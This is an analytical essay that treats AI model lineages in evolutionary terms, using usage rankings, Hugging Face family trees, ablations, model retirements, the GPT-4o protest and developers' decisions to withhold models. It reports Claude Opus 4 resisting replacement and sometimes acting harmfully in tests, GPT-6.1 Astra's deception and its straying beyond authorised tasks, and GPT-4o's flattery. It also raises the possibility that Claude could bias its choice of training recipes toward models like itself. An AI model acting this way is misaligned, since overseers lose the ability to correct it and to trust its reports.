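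In a securities filing from November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

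Anthropic can't meet those commitments from its present sales, so it must expect much higher revenue, presumably from models it has not yet built. Both customers' past choices and forecasts of what AI will be able to do influence this expectation. Investors who fund a new company with no product have to make similar forecasts.

These forecasts can partly fulfil themselves. If investors expect a developer to succeed, they may give it the money to buy more computing power, build a better model and attract more customers. A record of its spending and later success therefore won't show whether its earlier models deserved the investment.

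The size of a training run is also an incomplete measure of what a lineage receives. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

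If one developer uses four units of computing power for experiments and one for the final training run, while another uses one for experiments and four for the final run, both lineages receive five units. Counting only the final runs would make the second lineage appear four times as fit. To compare lineages by Harris's measure, researchers would need each developer's internal records of how it divided its computing power.

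### Who selects when Claude leads the research

AI models now do some of the work that shapes their successors. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate or understate Claude's contribution.

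Claude writes most of Anthropic's code but leads a much smaller share of its research. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from an earlier securities filing and adds that engineers increasingly direct and review the work. When Claude writes code to someone else's plan, it contributes to a successor without deciding what that successor should be like. When it leads a project, it probably engages in both directed variation, by proposing changes, and selection, by dropping ideas that seem to have failed.

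An AI may make most of the choices even when people make the final decision. Suppose researchers ask Claude to test ten training recipes and recommend two, then pick one of those themselves. Claude has rejected eight of the nine recipes that were not chosen. If it slightly favours recipes that produce models like itself, as some AI evaluators favour their own answers, the researchers may never see the recipes it rejected.

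The 26% figure doesn't show how often this happens or how much computing power depends on it. Anthropic could find out by recording who made each decision to continue or drop a line of work, how much computing power the decision affected and how often a person reversed Claude's choice. If Claude mostly led small experiments while people chose every large training run, people would still control most of the selection by Harris's measure.

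### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers of closed models reveal little about how their models descend from one another, but many people who modify open-weight models record the parent model on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and used these records to draw family trees, some of which went back nearly 40 generations.

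Most models in a tree leave no descendants. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had a family of 147 models, including 18 direct children. Five were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages, task and software library. They converted each model's labels into a list of numbers, counting rare terms more heavily than common ones, and calculated how closely two lists matched. They repeated the analysis with the models' written documentation. They did not compare the models' weights or behaviour, so two models with similar labels and documentation could answer questions very differently.

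Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent (siblings) were more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If 15% of children change a label at random, a child matches its parent 85% of the time, but two siblings both keep the label only 72% of the time. Siblings can be more alike only if most of them make the same change. If 80% replace the parent's label with the same new one, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and two siblings match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

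Some of this similarity probably comes from the tools people use. About 30% of derived models had documentation marked as automatically generated, and fine-tuning software seems to have produced much of it. Two people who use the same software will end up with similar labels even if they train on completely different data.

Some traits passed down more reliably than others. A child had the same licence as its parent in about 85% of recorded pairs and the same task in about 77%. When traits did change, they usually changed in one direction:

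- Licences moved from restrictive commercial terms, such as those for Google's Gemma models, to permissive or share-alike ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.
- Models listed fewer languages than their parents, and the change was mostly toward English.
- Documentation became shorter, with the parent's about twice as long as the child's on average.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures such as demand for English-language products and a preference for openness. But a difference between parent and child belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Showing selection for permissive licences would require evidence that models with such licences leave more descendants than comparable models without them. The drift toward English may also partly reflect labelling, since someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list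 only English, although the model can still write French.

The trees also omit relationships that nobody recorded, and they treat different sizes of the same developer's model as separate founders. The analysis of resemblance excluded merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents.

### What happens when researchers remove a component

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, published in April 2026, uses a different measure of fitness. Its author, Theodor Spiro, collected 935 ablations from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system and see how its benchmark performance changes. Spiro calculates the effect as

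Δ = (performance after the change − original performance) / |original performance|

If removing a component lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, Δ is −0.05. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% worsened performance, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial. He interprets the higher share of improvements in the experiments as the advantage of deliberate design over blind mutation.

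The experiments don't support that interpretation well. Designers had already chosen these components because they expected them to help. If removing one improves performance, the designers probably made a mistake. To measure the advantage of deliberate design, Spiro would need a record of every change designers tried, including unpublished failures.

The 13% figure also depends on how Spiro gathered the data. None of the 140 experiments he collected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that an AI model extracted from papers. Spiro thinks his own selection was too narrow. Extraction errors could also explain the gap, because a program that treated a higher error rate as a better score would record harmful removals as beneficial.

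Spiro also reports that the overall pattern of effects resembles the pattern in fruit flies and yeast. For most organisms, however, he had access only to published summaries and generated artificial data to match them. He accepts that the similarity might be a general property of systems with many parts. Deleting part of an ordinary program also tends to make it work worse, which can be explained without a theory of evolution.

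Because ablations show only what affects benchmark performance, the study is better evidence about how engineers build architectures than about which ones spread.

### How the rankings differ

Models rank differently depending on the measure, even within one set of records. Aubakirova and colleagues list the use and average price of several models. Gemini 2.0 Flash served about 35% more tokens than DeepSeek V3 0324, but DeepSeek's model cost 2.7 times as much per token, so customers spent about twice as much on DeepSeek's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet served about 1.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.0 Flash and brought in about 21 times as much money. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had no group of early customers who stayed with it, despite its heavy use.

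Rankings by tokens and by spending also differed in late 2026. DeepSeek's models led OpenRouter by tokens when Google overtook Anthropic in spending on November 30, for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Record | Leader | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week ending November 22, 2026 | Two DeepSeek models | Yicai Global |
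| Spending on OpenRouter, November 30, 2026 | Google ahead of Anthropic | EconoTimes |
| Customers still active after five months, 2025 | Early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Direct children on Hugging Face, 2025 | FLUX.1-dev, an image generator | Laufer and colleagues |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, 2025 | A detector of sexually explicit images | Laufer and colleagues |

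Some of these models, such as a DeepSeek chatbot and a filter for explicit images, don't compete with each other, so their positions in the ranking reflect demand for different kinds of software. A ranking is evidence of selection only when the same customers could have used any of the models for the same job.

### Estimating selection and heritability

Researchers can estimate how quickly one group of models is replacing another from the ratio of their shares. Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens to nearly 30% in about a year, so the ratio of their tokens to everyone else's rose from 0.012 to about 0.43, or about 35% a month. This figure overstates the usual rate because it compares an unusually low week with an unusually high one. It also combines the effects of ability, price, new releases and other changes.

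To find out how strongly customers select for a particular trait, researchers would have to separate these causes. Biologists do this by fitting an equation that includes several traits at once. For AI models, it might be

w/w̄ = a + b₁ · honesty + b₂ · price + b₃ · default placement + error

where w is a model's growth over some period and w̄ is the average. The coefficient b₁ estimates the effect of honesty among models with the same price and placement.

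Researchers can't tell from token counts whether customers prefer honesty if no company sells a cheap, honest model. For example, use of a cheap, misleading model might grow by a factor of 1.5 and use of an expensive, honest one by 1.0. Honesty would then appear to reduce growth, even if use of a cheap, honest model would have grown by 1.6 because customers prefer honesty and dislike only the price.

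Price changes can help show why customers choose a model, but most models rarely have them. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) found that 83% of 374 paid models kept the same price all month. Among the other 65, about half of the changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days. These temporary changes are useful because the model probably stayed the same. If customers leave when the price rises and return when it falls, price is the likely reason. Companies could test the effect of default placement in a similar way, by changing which model their app offers first for randomly chosen customers.

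Measuring heritability requires data on parents and offspring. For models with one parent, researchers could plot each child's success against its parent's and measure the slope. If models with 1,000 more downloads than average have children with 300 more than average, the slope is 0.3. But the children of a famous model also benefit from its publicity and existing customers. Most of Claude 3.5's users moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer model's early success came partly from Anthropic's existing business and not only from traits it shared with its predecessor.

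Animal breeders separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing by giving newborn animals to foster mothers. A rough equivalent on Hugging Face would be to compare downloads of models that the same person fine-tuned from different parent models in the same month, since they would have the same publisher and similar publicity. The site has enough recorded model families for this, but downloads by hobbyists may be a poor measure of commercial success.

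Closed commercial models form far fewer families. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter in December 2025. If each had released five successive models, researchers would have 40 parent–child pairs. If those pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.3 between the success of parents and children would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.56. Pairs from the same company are not independent, so the interval would probably be wider.

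## How AI models are retired

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it at any time, whatever its customers want. This control makes retirement look like the clearest act of selection, similar to a farmer culling an animal, though developers usually withdraw a model in stages, and its weights and descendants may remain after the last stage.

### What a retirement ends

A model can disappear in several ways:

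- Removal from an app: the developer takes the model off the menu in ChatGPT or a similar product, though other companies' software may still use it.
- API closure: the developer shuts the application programming interface (API), the paid connection through which other companies' programs send requests to the model.
- Archiving: the developer keeps the weights but no longer runs them for the public.
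- Deletion: the developer destroys the weights, so nobody can bring the model back unless a copy exists elsewhere.
- End of a lineage: nobody uses the model or anything derived from it.

A company may close a model's API before or after removing the model from its chat app. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the API for GPT-4.5 closed in July 2025, but OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until June 2026. With GPT-4o, OpenAI ended ChatGPT access first. A model can also close on one company's service and stay open on another's. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude and set their own closing dates on the services they run themselves, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

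How a developer retires a model affects which model its customers use next. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the customer has to pick a replacement and may pick a rival's. Google now often redirects requests instead. Since December 1, 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the Flash price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Usage records will therefore count these requests as use of the newer model, even though the customers didn't choose it.

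Retiring a model also ends some of the models derived from it. OpenAI hosts the versions that customers have fine-tuned from its models and shuts them down on the same schedule as the originals. But other related models stay in use. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that OpenAI kept ChatGPT's voice and image features, which use base models similar to GPT-4o's, when it retired the GPT-4o text model. A competitor's model distilled from GPT-4o's answers would also keep running. If a model's weights are open, the developer can shut down its own service but not other people's copies.

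Whole lineages seldom end this way, because developers nearly always name a successor. One exception is Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI scheduled the model's API to close on September 24, 2026 and recommended no replacement, though the company could still reuse Sora's training methods in another product.

### Time in service

The table shows how long 14 models were available on their developers' APIs or cloud platforms. Google publishes release dates next to retirement dates. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the starting date is the one in the model's technical name, which can be a few days before release.

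| Model | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 1,108 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 893 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 17, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 675 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 491 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 774 |
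| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 24, 2024 | May 24, 2025 | 365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 532 |
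| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 56 |

The median lifespan in the table is 486 days, or about 16 months. This probably understates how long models last, because the sample leaves out nearly all those still in service. A model released in the second half of 2026 can appear in the table only if it was retired unusually quickly, so Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google replaced after 56 days, is weak evidence that lifespans are getting shorter. A customer who thinks of "Gemini Flash" as one product may also see the change as an update rather than a retirement.

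Some models seem to be retired after a fixed term. Google closed all four versions of Gemini 1.5 exactly one year after releasing them, although customers are unlikely to have abandoned all four at the same rate. Anthropic promises to keep its newest models available for about a year. For example, it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, before November 9, 2027. If a model is retired after a fixed term, its time in service is weak evidence of how well it competed.

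Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and since December 2025 it has never given more than 62. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster closure. But in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for the remaining text versions of GPT-4o.

### Stated reasons and falling use

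Anthropic retires models mainly because of the cost of serving them. According to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models the company offers. For example, if every model needed at least 50 machines to hold its weights and handle sudden demand, a model with 5 million daily users might need 5,000 machines anyway, so the minimum wouldn't affect it. A model with 5,000 daily users would still need 50, which is ten times as many machines per user.

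OpenAI's reasons for retiring models vary, and include declining use, reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model. Both companies write that they retire old models as they launch safer and more capable ones, but neither lists a safety fault in a model as the reason for retiring it.

If low use leads a developer to retire a model, customers are selecting and the developer is only carrying out their decision. A decline in use is evidence of this only if it starts before the developer announces the retirement, because the announcement itself drives customers away. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did fall first. Demirer and colleagues found that most of its users moved to Claude 3.7 when it came out in February 2025, and Anthropic did not announce the older model's retirement until August.

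In other cases, the developer had already restricted access. In September 2025, OpenAI included the first version of GPT-4 in a group of models with declining use. But it had stopped accepting new customers for that version in January 2024, so use was almost certain to decline. Google similarly limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, on September 18, 2026, to save capacity, and wrote that it was not retiring them. It announced the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 45 days later.

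Low use before a retirement announcement is therefore not enough to show that customers rejected a model. A better measure would be the share of customers who still chose the old model when it and its replacement were both available to everyone and neither was the default.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o's retirement is the best documented. OpenAI released the model on May 13, 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any model except the original, by Wu's count. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and simultaneously removed GPT-4o for most users. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

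Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and complaints, many with the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the protest, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model for paying subscribers only (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

Subscribers only partly regained GPT-4o. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during an emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

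On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Its stated reasons were that newer models had the improvements in personality and creative work that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until April 3.

OpenAI closed the API versions on a different timetable. It closed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT on February 17, 2026, but kept older versions available for months. It plans to close the last of the text versions on January 14, 2027. People who missed the ChatGPT version could not return to it through the API, because OpenAI never published it as a fixed, dated model.

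The 0.1% figure apparently counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people on free accounts who couldn't select GPT-4o. If 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is also 100,000 people. GPT-4o's use had fallen after OpenAI removed it as the default, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have left it voluntarily.

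### What the protesters wanted

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them with GPT-4o mini. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
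| Conversational style or quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

Among posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 1% sought compensation or a similar remedy. Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons against one person's judgment of 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement. People who post under a protest hashtag also differ from ordinary users, so the percentages describe the campaign, not everyone who used GPT-4o.

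Part of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* compared posts that mentioned a loss of choice with other posts from the first nine days. About 28% of the first group also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Neither group expressed grief or attachment significantly more often. Forcing users off another popular model might have caused similar complaints about rights, so those complaints are poor evidence that people wanted GPT-4o's particular traits.

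### Preserving weights and interviewing models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said these commitments went further than any he had seen from other AI labs. Google's documentation describes retired models as permanently deactivated, which means customers can't use them but not necessarily that Google has deleted the weights.

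An archived model is like seed in a seed bank. Its fitness is zero while nobody runs it or builds on it, but the developer can still bring it back or use it as a parent, which would be impossible if it were deleted.

Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. It made these commitments because some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, models might have experiences that matter morally, and the prospect of retirement might lead models to behave unsafely. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes behaved harmfully when it had no acceptable way to prevent its replacement.

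Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's answers were mostly neutral about retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and for more help for users attached to a model. The company acted on both requests.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that researchers and users found the model unusually compelling. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before posting them but don't edit them.

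Anthropic made no such promise for other models and wrote only that it hoped to make past models public again at some point. By December 2026 it had closed API access to seven more models.

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that these retirements are disrespectful to the models. The essay, which Fiora Starlight wrote for the research group Anima Labs and describes as unfinished, reports that older Claude models object to retirement more strongly than newer ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler explanation is training, since Anthropic writes that part of the remedy is to train models to view retirement more positively. If it has done so, a model's calm answers in an interview are weak evidence of what it would have preferred without that training. Anthropic also accepts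 that context can bias the answers.

### Whether attachment prolonged GPT-4o's life

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that people who treat a model as a partner will resist its removal. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned to users can lead them to oppose its retirement. If this happens often, attachment raises a model's chance of survival, as in Hendrycks's example of charming chatbots.

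The August 2025 protest almost certainly kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for longer. Without the protest, OpenAI would presumably have removed the model for good after 451 days. It did so after 641, so the protest added at most 190 days, or 42%. OpenAI attributes the model's return to feedback from paying subscribers, some of whom preferred its warmth and some of whom needed time to move their work. But GPT-4o kept falling behind during those months, so the protest prolonged its service without making it fitter than its rivals.

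During the second protest, posting peaked around the February retirement, but OpenAI kept to its announced date. Strength of feeling therefore can't explain why only the first protest succeeded. By February, OpenAI had successors it considered warm enough, and so few users remained that it could accept losing them.

OpenAI treated less celebrated models about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 stayed four months longer and o3 six months longer, despite what OpenAI called limited usage. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal, compared with 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. However, GPT-4o was older than all of these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of users' attachment.

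Claude Opus 3 is better evidence for the claim, because Anthropic named users' affection as one of its reasons for keeping the model available. Soulmate, an app that offered AI companions, is evidence against it, because the app closed even though some users were so attached to it that they described the closure as a death.

### Whether successors inherited the missed traits

Users' attachment to a model could also spread its traits to later models, even if the model itself is retired. OpenAI writes that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a better personality, more support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. In the Price equation, these changes count as transmission rather than selection.

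Most of the evidence that GPT-4o's successors acquired the qualities people missed comes from OpenAI itself, and many protesters disagreed that they had. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after releasing it and less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's warmth survived, it was passed along OpenAI's line of models rather than preserved in any one of them.

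The new settings let users make the same model warm or reserved, so they no longer have to choose between models to get the manner they like. Their preferences therefore have less effect on which weights survive.

Researchers could partly settle this with a blind test in which former GPT-4o users talk with unnamed versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, then say which they would keep. If GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5, it probably has the GPT-4o traits that users missed in GPT-5. Outside researchers have little time left to run the test, because OpenAI plans to close API access to GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and to GPT-4o a month later.

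### How much one case can show

The case of GPT-4o shows that a protest can delay a model's retirement, but many models would have to be compared to show that selection favours those that users become attached to. The case is also famous partly because the protesters won. Users may have mourned other models to no effect, and nobody has counted those cases.

To test the claim, researchers could survey users about their attachment to each model before its developer announces its retirement, then record whether the developer extends the model's service. Suppose developers extended service for 50% of models with strongly attached users and 20% of other models. Researchers would need about 39 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but Anthropic has retired only 20 models in total.

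## When developers override demand and when they follow it

OpenAI followed demand when it brought GPT-4o back after users protested. It is harder to tell when a developer has overridden demand. A company that withholds a popular model may be protecting the public or its own reputation. Even a company that cared only about money would withhold the model if a scandal were likely enough.

### A test for override

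Four questions help to identify an override:

- What would demand have favoured? The best evidence is what customers chose before the developer stepped in.
- What did the developer do? It may have withdrawn a model, delayed it or retrained it.
- What did the decision cost? Lost sales are a cost, but the developer may have gained a better reputation, easier recruiting or a lower risk of lawsuits in return.
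- Did the change last into successors? If the next model has the same trait, the developer only postponed its spread.

The question about cost matters because a decision can go against customers' wishes and still be good business. A model might be expected to earn $300 million over the next three months but have a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost its developer $5 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so withholding the model is the profitable choice, and competition would favour a developer that withheld it. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $100 million, and withholding the model would give up an expected $200 million. Customers lose the model in both cases, but the developer overrides competition only when the risk is 2%.

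Outsiders rarely know these figures, but they can look for indirect evidence, such as a rival that gained customers after releasing a similar model in similar circumstances. The Price equation can't reveal a developer's motives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

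OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy partly to user ratings. During training, the company scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

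A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make training reward flattery. If the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user ratings add 3, training penalises the answer by 0.2 points when ratings have 20% of the weight, but rewards it by 0.2 points when they have 30%.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI followed demand, as far as it could measure it, and launched the update because of the users' positive reactions.

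OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The rollback is only weak evidence that OpenAI overrode demand. Test users had liked the update, but feedback after the launch was one of the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. The company doesn't say how much its own judgment contributed. The ratings and the later complaints could both have been sincere, because people may enjoy each flattering answer and still dislike an assistant that always flatters them. OpenAI also gave up little by withdrawing the update, since customers got back a version they had been using a few days earlier.

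The effect on later models is mixed. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. But in Naveed and Fain's experiment, the later model GPT-5.4-mini was still more accurate under pressure when told to be objective.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

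Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. In April 2025, the company had launched an update despite its testers' doubts, so its launch process seems to have become stricter. But the researchers in 2026 could point to safety tests that the model had failed, whereas the testers in 2025 had only an impression. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will block a launch when a model fails safety tests, but not that it will block one when every test looks good and only its staff are uneasy.

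Customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can observe whether they would have chosen it. Successful new models usually gain users within weeks, and many customers would probably have adopted this one without noticing its dishonesty. If they had known about it, some might have preferred to wait. OpenAI may therefore have overridden the choice customers would have made at first, but not the one they would have made with better information.

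OpenAI, by contrast, cleared a model with a dangerous ability for release with stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra* reports that the model, an earlier Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Customers pay for ability, including the ability to find flaws in their own software, but few would pay for a model that deceives them. Withholding a deceptive model therefore costs a developer less in the long run than withholding a capable one.

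OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes growing risks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Another incident could have driven customers away and brought stricter regulation.

The direct cost to OpenAI was modest, at most two months of sales of a newer model, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 by retraining GPT-6.1, it kept the line and changed its traits, but if it went back to an earlier version, it discarded GPT-6.1's line, much as a breeder culls animals with unwanted traits.

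The stricter process may outlast the delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that tougher requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. To check whether the dishonesty is gone, evaluators would have to give GPT-6.2 the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, along with new ones that OpenAI had not used while fixing the problem.

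### Anthropic's delayed training and paused releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay training its next model and pause the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as voluntary moves toward rules he wants for the whole industry.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Current models remain available, and more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

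*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week pause is a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Moving 100 experts could be a bigger loss than the delay if they stay in their new jobs after January.

But the delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate the effects of Anthropic's delay and of waiting periods, during which a developer can't use a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only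 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
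| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The two sets of estimates come from the same mathematical model, so they don't confirm each other. The reasoning behind the small number is still plausible. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the training run will start later but with better methods.

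The delay could still matter even if it doesn't slow AI progress. Six weeks of security work could prevent a large harm if thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights. Anthropic's next model will probably receive about the same computing power as before, only later, so the Claude line loses fitness only if customers move to rivals during the delay and stay with them.

The pause in releases is more likely to be an override of demand. Anthropic will withhold new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Unlike an untrained model, a finished one could earn money immediately. Customers also have little reason to demand strict filters, because misuse mostly harms other people and the filters sometimes block legitimate requests. The amount of revenue lost depends on whether Anthropic has a finished model ready to sell and how long the pause lasts.

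Both decisions may also bring commercial benefits. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread through "market-like forces". When new employees chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he tells them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually then become more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But if restraint attracts enough good researchers to make up for the commercial losses, Anthropic is competing for staff rather than overriding competition.

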